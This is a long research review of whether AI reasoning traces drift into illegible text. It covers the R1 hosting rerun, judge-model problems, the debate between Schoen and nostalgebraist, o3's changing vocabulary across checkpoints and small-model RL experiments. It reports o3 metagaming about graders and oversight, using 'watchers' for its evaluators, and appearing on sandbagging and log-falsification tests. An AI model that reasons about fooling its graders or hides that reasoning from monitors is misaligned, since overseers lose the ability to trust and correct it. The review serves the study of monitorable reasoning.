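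The scores of the two smaller models are also puzzling. DeepSeek-AI trained them to imitate examples it had filtered to remove mixed languages, and used no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. If reinforcement learning causes illegibility, these models should have scored about as well as V3, unless they learned it from R1's text. A fault in running the models or in GPT-4o's grading could also explain their scores.

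### The rerun of R1

In April 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a rerun of Jose's R1 experiment. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 wrote long, fluent traces even on hard questions, but some hosts ran it badly. On those hosts, it sometimes produced random-token text, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup". Jose's examples resembled this text.

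According to Jose's logs, all the R1 requests had gone to one host, Targon. By the time of the rerun, only Novita and Azure still offered R1 through OpenRouter. Azure often returned no final answer, apparently because the trace had used up the available space, so nostalgebraist used Novita. The rest of the setup matched Jose's: the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions, without their multiple-choice options, three traces per question, and GPT-4o as judge.

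| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The judge criticized those three for chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing. Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of traces were highly illegible, a figure nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the shared data. Novita's share is zero whether or not that figure is correct.

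The accuracy figures suggest that the fault was Targon's. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran R1 with its weights rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. If only Novita had been running R1 incorrectly, we would expect its answers to be worse, but they were wrong less often, by 11.5 percentage points. With about 300 answers from each host, that difference is roughly three standard errors if we treat the answers as independent. The difference in fully correct answers is only about one standard error. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

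A hosting fault could also produce some of the patterns that Jose found. Suppose a fault gives meaningless tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at every step. A trace of 5,000 tokens then has a 99% chance of containing at least one, while an answer of 300 tokens has a 26% chance. Each stray token also becomes part of the input for the next step, which makes more odd text likely. Long traces would be affected most, especially towards the end, and hard questions tend to need long traces. The questions with the worst text on Targon were harder than average, since Novita's answers to them were also wrong more often (48%, against 29% overall).

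Jose found that the text always became legible again for the final answer. This is harder to attribute to bad hosting, because in nostalgebraist's experience, badly hosted versions of R1 can garble the answer too.

Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" evidence of bad hosting and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had selected hosts by OpenRouter's labels and now thought that testing the model's abilities on each host first would have been better. Jose argued, and nostalgebraist agreed, that the lower accuracy did not show the strange text to be useless, because text can help a model even if readable reasoning would have helped more.

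The rerun covered only R1. Nobody has shown that the same fault affected R1-Zero or QwQ, and Jose thinks, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depend less on the host. Two of the paper's other findings come from QwQ. Cutting off a trace where it becomes illegible lowers accuracy, and legibility barely correlates with correctness when QwQ answers the same question many times.

The sampling temperature can have a similar effect on text. A high temperature flattens the model's token probabilities, so the software picks unlikely tokens more often. Jose recalls that a low temperature made illegible traces less common. DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning because higher values led to incoherent text. Temperature and hosting faults can both change text without changing the trained weights, so strange output from a released model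 is not yet evidence about its training.

One check is to run the same weights on another host, at the recommended temperature, and compare both legibility and accuracy. If the text becomes clearer and the answers improve, the first host was probably at fault. This is easy to do for open models, but outsiders can't do it for a closed model such as o3. A configuration error seems less likely for o3, though, because OpenAI both trained and hosts it.

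### The problem with judge models

Even if the model is hosted correctly, the illegibility score depends on the judge. The writer lbernick wanted to extend Jose's work but had trouble reproducing R1's illegible traces, as described in *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026). In a comment to Jose, lbernick reported that different judge models did not give very consistent scores. Their scores also seemed to depend on other features of the text, such as Chinese words that made sense in context. Jose had heard a related complaint that the judge gave overly high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

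A single judge score for text drift combines changes with very different causes. A coherent Chinese phrase could come from a small change in which language the model tends to use, a dense chemical formula from the topic, and a burst of random words from a hosting fault. All three can raise the score, and so can switching judges. lbernick considers judge scores useful as a first filter, but doubts that they are precise enough to show whether illegible text contributes to a model's reasoning.

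Counting the share of words in the target language, which DeepSeek-AI used as a reward, avoids some of these problems. The count needs no judge model, gives the same result each time, and lets readers know what is being measured, but it would miss compression and shifts in meaning.

### Why Claude's readable traces prove little

Claude's traces were the readable exception in Jose's study. Jose argued that models can probably reason readably with little loss of performance, partly because Claude models performed at the highest level while doing so. However, Jose cautioned that Claude gained less from writing out its reasoning than other leading models did, so Anthropic may have used less reinforcement learning on long reasoning.

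Readable traces would be more informative if the reward grader had never seen them during training. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic accidentally sent reasoning traces to the grader in some training episodes for several recent models, without telling the grader what to do with them. A commenter under nostalgebraist's rerun says that traces leak into reinforcement learning "at least 8% of the time", but gives no source and names no company, so the figure may be unreliable. In a training run the size of R1-Zero's, 8% would be more than 400,000 traces.

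A grader that sees the reasoning as well as the answer may give a slightly better grade when the reasoning is clear and sensible. Training would then make such wording more common, even if nobody intended it to. The run would no longer be outcome-based reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

Bronson Schoen, a researcher who helped publish and analyze o3's traces, thinks it is obvious that Anthropic's training puts pressure on Claude's reasoning text, whether on purpose or by accident. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, at first disagreed, but in a later comment that Schoen quotes, he guesses that leaked traces have been a problem in every Claude model, and that they matter at least as much as the training on reasoning text before Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also expects some of the effect to carry over if Anthropic starts new models from the traces of older ones. These are guesses about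 a private training process, but they are plausible enough that we can't treat Claude as an example of what happens when a developer ignores the reasoning text.

The effect of accidentally grading reasoning text is also uncertain. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned o3 on reasoning text during safety training, and o3 then repeated filler words more often, which surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist argues that if deliberate training on reasoning text can make it less readable, nobody should be sure that accidental grading made Claude's more readable.

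### Is strange text the default?

Schoen has argued at length with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn about what outcome-based reinforcement learning does to reasoning text if developers do nothing to keep it readable. Part of the argument is in the comments on 1a3orn's post *The unintelligibility is ours*.

Schoen thinks words will change their meanings by default, and expects compression too, because developers usually penalize length somehow. Schoen does not argue that models invent a new language, and thinks there are probably easy ways to keep traces readable, although nobody knows how these would affect faithfulness. The main evidence is that o3 began using some words differently during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Schoen also cites R1-Zero, whose unreadable traces led DeepSeek-AI to start R1's training on edited examples and add a reward for consistent language. When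 a company's traces suddenly read like a polite assistant's prose, Schoen first suspects that the company has trained on them.

In nostalgebraist's view, there is little evidence about what makes traces more or less readable. At present levels of ability, the need to get answers right probably constrains the wording only loosely, so the wording depends on the starting model and on messy details of the training run. nostalgebraist considers o3 an outlier, having read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families and found nothing as strange, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and some probably had more reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, R1 discussed in full sentences whether a carbon atom could carry both a fluorine atom and an alcohol group, while o3 wrote lines such as "But vantage illusions parted." If a simple recipe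 produced text like this by default, nostalgebraist would expect some other developer's model to have written this way by now.

1a3orn largely agrees, but counts the strange text in o3 and several GPT-5 models as a single piece of evidence because these models come from one company and probably share data and methods. Jose's study was the only other independent source for anything like a new language. 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from other open models, partly to reproduce Jose's results, and found no unintelligible text that seemed to arise naturally. 1a3orn accepts that a model might learn to use "watchers" for whoever grades it, but considers new jargon very different from a new language. Schoen answered that nobody in the argument had claimed otherwise.

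They also disagree about how representative the published examples are. A commenter on the post accepts that the weirdness is real but calls the examples cherry-picked. Schoen rejects this because the study of o3's traces almost always paired selected examples with random ones and compared the traces' word frequencies with those in web text from around 2017. The frequencies are the better answer because they can show that odd words are common, but they can't show whether the words have acquired new meanings.

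nostalgebraist's sharpest objection is that Schoen's view may not rule anything out. Unreadable traces count as evidence for the default, while readable ones can be explained by countermeasures that the developer took or might have taken. nostalgebraist pointed out that Schoen had used R1 in both ways, first citing its illegible traces in Jose's paper and later attributing its legible ones to DeepSeek's countermeasures. R1-Zero was a further difficulty for anyone who trusted Jose's scores. It averaged 4.59 and R1 averaged 4.30, so DeepSeek's editing would seem to have achieved very little.

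Schoen replied that nostalgebraist was mixing up two kinds of training pressure, fine-tuning o3 on text during safety training and rewarding Claude's traces for sounding helpful, and that there was no reason for them to have the same effect. Schoen saw no contradiction in R1's case, because R1-Zero wrote gibberish and mixed languages, DeepSeek-AI took measures against this, and some illegibility remained. The exchange ended with both saying it was no longer worth the effort.

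In reply, Schoen explains how R1 could fit the view but doesn't name a result that would count against it. But Schoen's claim about the default would be in doubt if a developer documented a long run of outcome-based reinforcement learning, with no grading of the traces and no edited examples at the start, in which the words kept their meanings throughout. The objection therefore applies to the use of released models as evidence, since their training is mostly secret, more than to the claim itself.

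R1-Zero is the closest released model to one trained only on human text and reinforcement learning, and it supports Schoen only in part. DeepSeek-AI reports poor readability and language mixing in its traces, but neither is meaning shift. R1-Zero also did not start from purely human text, because the pretraining data for its base model, V3-Base, included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to the supplement. The data also included a large amount of mathematical and programming text containing reasoning. 1a3orn doubts that anyone will again train a reasoning model from human text and reinforcement learning alone, because developers now tend to alternate reinforcement learning with further training on selected text. If so, it may soon be impossible to observe what reinforcement learning alone does to the reasoning text of a major model pretrained on human text.

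Either view limits what we can infer about a released model's mechanisms from its traces. If Schoen is right, readable traces may only mean that the developer worked to make them readable, and the network could still have changed a great deal. If nostalgebraist is right, unreadable traces may be an accident of the training recipe, and another model with much the same mechanisms could write normal English.

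### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

To nostalgebraist, GPT-5.1 writes less strangely than o3 and more like a person, so the trend from o3 doesn't simply continue in OpenAI's later models. Schoen agrees that the GPT-5 generation sounds more like an ordinary assistant, and sees this as a reason to suspect training on the reasoning traces.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, used non-Latin script in its reasoning more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The evaluation company Apollo Research measured this for the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. In a passage that Schoen quotes, Apollo reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. At these rates, a 4,000-token trace would contain about 22 such tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex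 and fewer than one in either earlier model.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of English ones in otherwise English reasoning. They were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A count of foreign words therefore includes both text that a bilingual reader could follow and text that may be of no use to the model.

Schoen argues that the result counts against explaining every case of strange text by a separate configuration mistake, because such explanations are made after the fact and would not have predicted this result. But a more than 30-fold increase between two released models doesn't measure text drift, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex may differ in their pretraining, edited examples and training tasks. The increase would be better evidence about reinforcement learning if OpenAI had also published the rate in GPT-5.3-Codex's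 base model, or at several points during its training.

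## How o3's vocabulary changed across training checkpoints

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have compared what o3 wrote at different points in its training. Their work appears to be the only detailed public record of how a frontier model's text drifted during training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025) includes counts of unusual words. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined what some of the words referred to.

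### Why checkpoints are better evidence than finished models

When two released models write differently, the cause could be their pretraining data, their edited examples, their hosts or their reinforcement learning. Checkpoints from one run share a base model and early training, and researchers can test them all on the same questions with the same software, temperature and judge. If a late checkpoint then differs from an early one by more than sampling noise, the training between them must be the cause.

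Checkpoints also come in a known order. If an odd word becomes common before safety training begins, safety training can't have caused it.

A developer may still change the tasks, the reward or the length limit partway through a run, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1-Zero's length limit. Comparing checkpoints then shows which stretch of training changed the text, but not what in that stretch caused the change.

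The early and late checkpoints of o3 come from its "capabilities-focused" reinforcement learning, which trained the model to do tasks well and came before any training aimed at safety or alignment. A comment exchange under the LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* confirms that safety training took place between the late checkpoint and the release.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied only part of this reinforcement learning, so their early checkpoint is not the base model. They also don't describe the reward in detail. It may have included a length penalty or some other pressure on the wording, so we can't be sure the training was purely outcome-based.

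### Counting the odd words

To find unusual vocabulary, Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appeared in reasoning traces with how often they appeared in general web text, using a 2017 source by Tatman. The words that stood out included "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage", "marinade" and "overshadow". In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen recalled that such words were very rare at first, about as rare as in the web text, and became far more common during capabilities training.

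The rise was very large for some words. A LessWrong commenter, citing the 2025 paper, says that "overshadow" reached up to 60,000 times its frequency in web text. With that increase, a word that normally occurs once in five million words would occur 12 times in every thousand.

A high ratio to web text can reflect the subject of the questions rather than drift. Traces about organic chemistry, for example, will contain "enantiomer" far more often than web text does at any checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions removes most of this problem. The low starting rates are therefore at least as informative as the high final ones, since they show that the questions alone did not elicit these words.

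Schoen and colleagues also counted the odd words on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions that Jose later used. The words were even more frequent per reasoning token there than on alignment tests. Because the count is per token, longer traces can't explain the difference. GPQA questions don't involve anyone checking up on the model, so the unusual subject matter of alignment tests can't be the main reason for these words.

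Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's odd words varied by test, with "illusions" appearing constantly in some and "marinade" much more often in others. Schoen roughly estimates that the odd words make sense about a third of the time. When "illusions" makes sense, it is usually close to its English meaning, as in giving the illusion of passing a test. Schoen has never seen it stand for something unrelated.

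Schoen's best guess, which is close to 1a3orn's, is that the model began repeating these words for some unknown reason and then sometimes found a use for them. Schoen thinks the words are much closer to noise than to a hidden code. These are impressions from reading many traces, and nobody has published a measurement of how often the words carry meaning. If most uses are close to noise, the counts show that training changed which words the model tends to write, but little about how it solves a chemistry problem.

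### How "watchers" came to refer to graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" only through extensive manual review. These words were harder to notice than "disclaim" and "illusions" because the sentences around them often read normally.

The researchers were looking for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the story in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. If a test tells a story about a factory, reasoning about a program that will score the model's output is metagaming, but reasoning about an inspector who visits the factory is not, because the inspector is part of the story.

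Across five alignment tests, the three words were rare early in the reinforcement learning and became more common later, when a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story. Schoen describes the early uses as referring to things like whatever checks the answer to the particular problem. By the late checkpoint, "watchers" more often meant whoever might be judging the model's answers. Schoen recalls that a language model sorted the uses into inside and outside the story, so the exact shares depend partly on its judgments.

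Metagaming could have become more common just because the traces got longer, as with the count of "wait" in R1-Zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this in Log Falsification, a test in which the model has to record readings that exceed a required limit. In this test, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per trace stayed roughly constant.

Another comparison suggests that the change was more than a general preference for words about testing. In one version of a test, the model reads that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. Several measures of reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but they showed no significant increase in a second version, where scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment. A general preference for certain words should have affected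 both versions. The model's text seems to have become more sensitive to a particular kind of incentive.

### Did the meaning change, or only the topic?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that these terms changed meaning during training. They report that the model used the terms more often and that a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. But both trends could also appear if the terms kept their meaning and the model started to discuss graders more.

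Suppose that at both checkpoints, the model writes "watchers" ten times per million tokens for characters in a story, and also uses the word in 5% of its references to outside overseers. Now suppose it makes 100 such references per million tokens early in training and 1,000 late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| "Watchers" inside the story | 10 | 10 |
| "Watchers" outside the story | 5 | 50 |
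| All uses | 15 | 60 |
| Share outside the story | 33% | 83% |

The word becomes four times as common and its typical referent changes, even though the model uses it according to the same rule throughout.

The topic of the model's reasoning did change. The share of alignment-test traces in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general increased on both alignment tests and engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked the word "reward", and its use followed the same pattern as that of "watchers". Since "reward" is the standard term for what reinforcement learning provides, a change in topic alone could easily explain its pattern.

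We could separate the two explanations by measuring how often o3 says "watchers" rather than "grader" when it refers to a grader. If it did so more often at later checkpoints, its vocabulary changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya instead publish the fraction of uses of "watchers" that refer to graders.

"Redwood" is a clearer case of a word with an unusually broad meaning. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as the source of a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so the wrong name may not have been a simple mistake. In their five tests, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", at a rate of up to 0.35 times per thousand reasoning tokens, or about once every 3,000 tokens.

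Another example is "autop", which o3 uses in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader". A reader asked Schoen whether o3 had learned about a real program of that name. Schoen repeated the word-count analysis for "autop" and found that its frequency also started near zero and increased significantly during capabilities training. Because o3 uses the word in such varied ways, Schoen leans towards thinking it is general shorthand for anything related to a testing setup, perhaps derived from a 2020 method called AutoPrompt. The word is rare in ordinary text, so it had little earlier meaning to shift from and is closer to new jargon.

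Even "myself" may have a special use. OpenAI's models write their reasoning in the analysis channel, which is separate from the final answer. Schoen speculates that "myself" refers to whatever is writing in that channel, as distinct from "ChatGPT". One late-checkpoint trace supports this reading, as the model writes "Myself (analysis channel) is internal".

These examples make it likely that some vocabulary did change, but the published trends for "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" don't show how much of the change was in the words' meaning and how much was in the topics discussed. Either change matters to a person trying to follow the traces, but the difference is important for inferring a change in mechanism, because a model can start mentioning graders more often by using concepts it already has.

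Schoen and Nitishinskaya report some evidence for this in a footnote. Over this period, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked to classify them afterwards. They suggest that its tendency to mention evaluations may have changed, rather than its ability to recognize them. This tests only one ability, though, and the network could have changed in ways that don't affect it.

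### Where the repeated filler words came from

Released o3 sometimes repeats filler words in long runs, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", which are probably the best-known example of strange reasoning text. Schoen originally attributed these runs entirely to reinforcement learning for capabilities, but changed this view after seeing that traces from checkpoints before safety training did not have the same extreme repetition. A footnote to the comments on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also describes such repetition as "relatively infrequent" before alignment training, in contrast to the final o3.

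Schoen now attributes most of the repetition to the later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies example outputs and adjusts the weights to make every token in them more probable. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* describes a version for safety in which the examples include reasoning traces that discuss the company's safety rules, so the training directly affects the wording of the traces as well as the answers.

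It is unclear how this could lead to repeated filler. The example traces may already have contained some of the odd words, so that fine-tuning taught the model to write them, but this is a guess because the data is unpublished. Fine-tuning may instead have disturbed a fairly stable habit, causing the model to get stuck in loops.

Reinforcement learning still seems partly responsible for the filler words, since the individual words became common during capabilities training. They still turn up in odd places at the late checkpoint, where one trace refers to "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". Later training then seems to have strung the words together. nostalgebraist agrees that the earlier traces lack the loops but still finds them substantially harder to read than any other model's.

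The evidence for the new explanation is also fairly informal. It rests mainly on Schoen's reading of traces, and no one has published a count of repeated runs at each checkpoint. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the late checkpoint and the release. Schoen notes that the comparison doesn't prove supervised fine-tuning must harm legibility. A cleaner experiment would be to take the late checkpoint, apply only the fine-tuning, and count the repetitions before and after.

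If Schoen is right, repeated filler would have been a misleading warning sign in o3. It was mostly rare during the reinforcement learning, while o3's use of "watchers" was changing, and became common only after a different kind of training. The change in "watchers" does date from the reinforcement learning, but finding it took extensive manual review, which weakens the case for text drift as an easy indicator.

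Safety training also altered what the traces were about. The share with metagaming moved in different directions on different tests:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the fall in Log Falsification meant that the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it, because the traces look the same in both cases. If the model had stopped thinking about oversight, that would be a change in how it reaches its answer, but much of that process could still be in place if it had only stopped writing about it.

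### The missing measurements inside the network

All of this evidence comes from one developer and part of one training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that more recent reinforcement learning runs also led to more metagaming. OpenAI also saw more reasoning about the reward process when it gave further capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, although it did not investigate this in depth. These results, which come from the same company, make it less likely that the change in topic was an accident of a single run, but they don't show that the same words would change their meanings again.

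The five alignment tests are also a small sample. Schoen and Nitishinskaya first chose them for technical reasons and say there is no principled reason to average over these five. They don't report how "watchers" changed on GPQA, where the model has little reason to think about oversight. Finding that the word kept its ordinary meaning there would favor the explanation by topic.

Nobody has published measurements of o3's internal activity at the same checkpoints, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about mechanism. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that there were no public interpretability results on the odd words. Outsiders can't easily make these measurements because o3's weights are private and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI did release, doesn't write in the same degraded way.

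In the one attempt to intervene inside the network, Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered the late checkpoint and the released o3 along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment, which they derived from contrasting pairs of prompts. The results were mixed. On some tests, steering either way had the same effect on the model's behavior, which would be surprising if the direction encoded a simple belief about whether the situation was a test. They take this as support for their view that "evaluation versus deployment" is the wrong concept for this model.

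Running the steering experiment on the early checkpoint as well might have revealed a change in mechanism. If the direction had worked there and failed later, that would have been some evidence that reinforcement learning had changed how the network represents evaluation. Testing the checkpoints in between could then have shown whether the change came before or after "watchers" began to refer to graders. If the direction had already failed on the early checkpoint, that would have suggested that the model never represented the distinction that way, or that the prompts were a poor way to find it.

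## Training experiments that try to make the text drift

In a training experiment, the researcher decides what changes. If two runs share a starting model, questions and reward but use different sampling temperatures, any lasting difference in their text comes from the temperature or from chance, and repeated runs can rule out chance. Researchers can't make this comparison with OpenAI's o3 checkpoints.

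*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the SPAR project, is the most direct attempt. Its team wanted to produce a small model with unreadable reasoning for others to study. They started from two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and trained them with GRPO, usually on 128 questions per step with five outputs per question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger collection that also contains olympiad problems.

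To save computing power, the team froze the original weights and trained rank-32 adapters, small additions that can change a weight matrix in at most 32 independent directions. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the readability of some traces from 0 to 100.

### High sampling temperature

Raising the temperature sharply increases how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Suppose a model is almost certain of the next token, and 100,000 other tokens have a probability of one in a billion each. At temperature 1, the software picks one of them 0.01% of the time. This rises to about 1.2% at temperature 1.3 and about 9% at 1.5. Some of the resulting traces still reach the right answer, and GRPO then reinforces the stray tokens along with the rest of the trace.

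The SPAR team trained on GSM8K with a temperature of 1.5 and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. In several runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more nonsense tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. The team saw little or no strange text at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus.

On Big-Math, the same model trained at temperature 1.5 on about 64,000 problems, without the bonus. It eventually wrote some nonsense even when the team sampled from it at temperature 1, so training had made nonsense more probable and the sampling temperature was no longer the only cause. The team doesn't know why the bonus seemed necessary on GSM8K but not on Big-Math, or why a comparison model trained at temperature 1 was less readable than the high-temperature model on questions that it got wrong.

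The nonsense appeared between passages of ordinary, correct working. Occasionally a strange token replaced a name or the opening words of a step, but the readable text still contained the reasoning needed for the answer, and a person could check the arithmetic after crossing out the nonsense. If the model had invented a code, some step of the argument should have been missing from the readable text.

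This suggests that the model still solved the problems much as it had before and had learned to ignore the noise. Learning to ignore it also requires some change inside the network, but probably a modest one, since training an adapter was enough to produce it within a 234-step GSM8K run. However, the team judged the tokens useless mainly from reading traces, so the tokens might still have helped by giving the network extra forward passes before the answer.

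Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and 并不意味 ("does not mean"), appeared in several runs with different random seeds. If chance alone decided which useless words spread, each run should have ended up with different ones. Something in the starting model or the training setup must therefore favor these tokens, and the team suggests checking whether the starting model already gives them unusually high probability. If it does, the strange vocabulary is partly a product of earlier training.

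Temperature is an imperfect way to reproduce what happened to o3 because it degraded the wording of the final answers as well as the reasoning. The team also describes a setting of 1.5 as somewhat unrealistic.

### Rewarding distance from the starting model

The team also reversed the usual KL penalty, so that training rewarded the model for moving away from its reference model. Many models trained this way kept solving the problems with clear reasoning, then filled the end of the output with random or repeated tokens. In one example, hundreds of punctuation marks follow a correct solution. This is an easy way to earn the reward, because text added after a finished solution is unlikely to make it wrong.

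The sampling temperature also affected whether the text drifted. With a KL coefficient of −0.05 and a temperature of 0.3, the models' reasoning often stayed fully readable after two passes through GSM8K. Training can reinforce only the tokens that the model samples, and at this temperature the model almost never samples unlikely ones.

The junk at the end of these outputs is clearly text drift, but we can learn little from it about problem solving. The training rewarded KL divergence, so a measure of KL divergence would register the junk too. When the team asked models about their strange tokens, the models' explanations didn't refer to the tokens they had actually written. This is only weak evidence that the tokens meant nothing, because a model might use a code without being able to describe it.

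### Length budgets

Tight length limits seem more likely to produce unreadable reasoning, because a model might save space by inventing a shorthand. The SPAR team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.002 for every token above or below a set budget.

After training on 8,000 examples with a mix of 10-token and 500-token budgets, the model had cut its responses to the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens, which was still far over budget. It shortened them through ordinary conciseness. Its accuracy was 86.5% on these problems and 88.8% on the 500-token problems, where it sometimes made up a second problem to fill the space.

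Longer training exposed a weakness in the reward. Under a 50-token budget, a correct 450-token solution receives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same as the average reward for a 50-token guess that is right one time in five. After about 30,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped calculating and produced answers of exactly 50 tokens.

The team then removed the penalty for small deviations and tightened the budget gradually. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally legible. None of the runs produced effective reasoning that was too compressed for humans to read, although the team acknowledges that larger models or better rewards might.

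A commenter under the post described the opposite problem. While they were training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to forecast prediction markets, its traces got shorter, apparently because the questions were too hard for reasoning to help, so they added a penalty for traces outside a set range of lengths. A range of 600 ± 400 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 ± 200 gave strange text, and a range around 1,600 gave complete nonsense. The nonsense appeared sooner at higher temperatures.

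The model's traces had averaged about 1,600 tokens before training, so the last range didn't require more text than the model used to write. It apparently forced the model to keep writing after the extra words had proved useless in training. This is only an anecdote, because the commenter was studying something else and had deleted the logs, leaving one example trace. But it offers a simple explanation for filler: the model has nothing useful to add but must still reach a required length.

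### Chinese words in logic puzzles

Language mixing can appear without any of these unusual settings. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They used a temperature of 0.7 and kept a small KL penalty. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. During the first 1,800 of the 3,600 steps, Chinese words gradually appeared in the English responses. Other researchers have traced language mixing to the reinforcement-learning stage.

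Xie and colleagues found that responses with certain foreign words generally scored lower, and concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. This is only a correlation. Harder puzzles could lead to both wrong answers and long traces, which give the model more chances to switch language. And if mixing made the model fail puzzles it would otherwise have solved, training should have made mixing rarer, but it became more common.

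The same analysis links "re-evaluate" to much higher scores and "reevaluate" to lower ones. The hyphen presumably doesn't affect the reasoning, and "reevaluate" almost never appeared, so its average score depends on very few responses. The averages for foreign words may be similarly unreliable. *Logic-RL* is better evidence that language mixing can grow during reinforcement learning than that it affects the reasoning.

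### Gibberish in a large training run at Meta

Schoen and nostalgebraist also discussed a Meta paper, apparently *CWM* (2025), in their argument about whether strange text is the default. It describes a 32-billion-parameter programming model trained for more than 16,500 steps with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. In some tasks, the model repairs real software over up to 128 rounds of commands and results.

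According to *CWM*, gibberish usually lowers the reward and therefore becomes rarer early in training. Later it can increase again, because some successful attempts contain gibberish and training reinforces it. This happens especially in the software tasks, where one attempt can run to 131,000 tokens and a single final reward applies to all of them, whether or not they contributed to the result.

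Meta's researchers stopped the increase with a filter that discarded any attempt containing a rare token to which the model had given a log-probability below −log(128,256) − 2. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the threshold is about −13.8, or a probability of about one in a million.

The filter catches only words sampled by accident, which the model gave a low probability. If a model had come to rely on an odd word, it would give that word a high probability, and the filter would let it through. Since discarding the accidents was enough to stop the gibberish from growing, it probably began as sampling noise that training would otherwise have reinforced. Like a count of rare words, the filter would also miss shifts in what words mean.

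nostalgebraist accepted the Meta result as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but doubted that it explains why some leading models are more readable than others. Schoen took it as a sign from an unrelated developer that drift is to some extent the default. The passage about the filter gives no rate of gibberish with or without it, so it can't settle how much text would have drifted.

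### Training for longer

If useless words spread by chance, longer runs should give them more opportunity to do so. NVIDIA designed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) for such runs. A KL penalty measured from a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward and stalls training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that this happens after a few hundred steps. ProRL therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model being trained, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1-Zero.

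NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the 1.5-billion-parameter model that the SPAR team used. The training covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight successive runs, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and a temperature of 1.2. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles.

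The text went wrong once, in the third run, when responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. NVIDIA's team then penalized responses that didn't end properly, which brought the length down somewhat. *Scaling Up RL* reports no other strange text, but it doesn't measure legibility, so this is weak evidence that there was none. Still, the SPAR team saw almost no strange text at a temperature of 1.3, and NVIDIA's team used a lower one, so it would have been surprising to see many random tokens.

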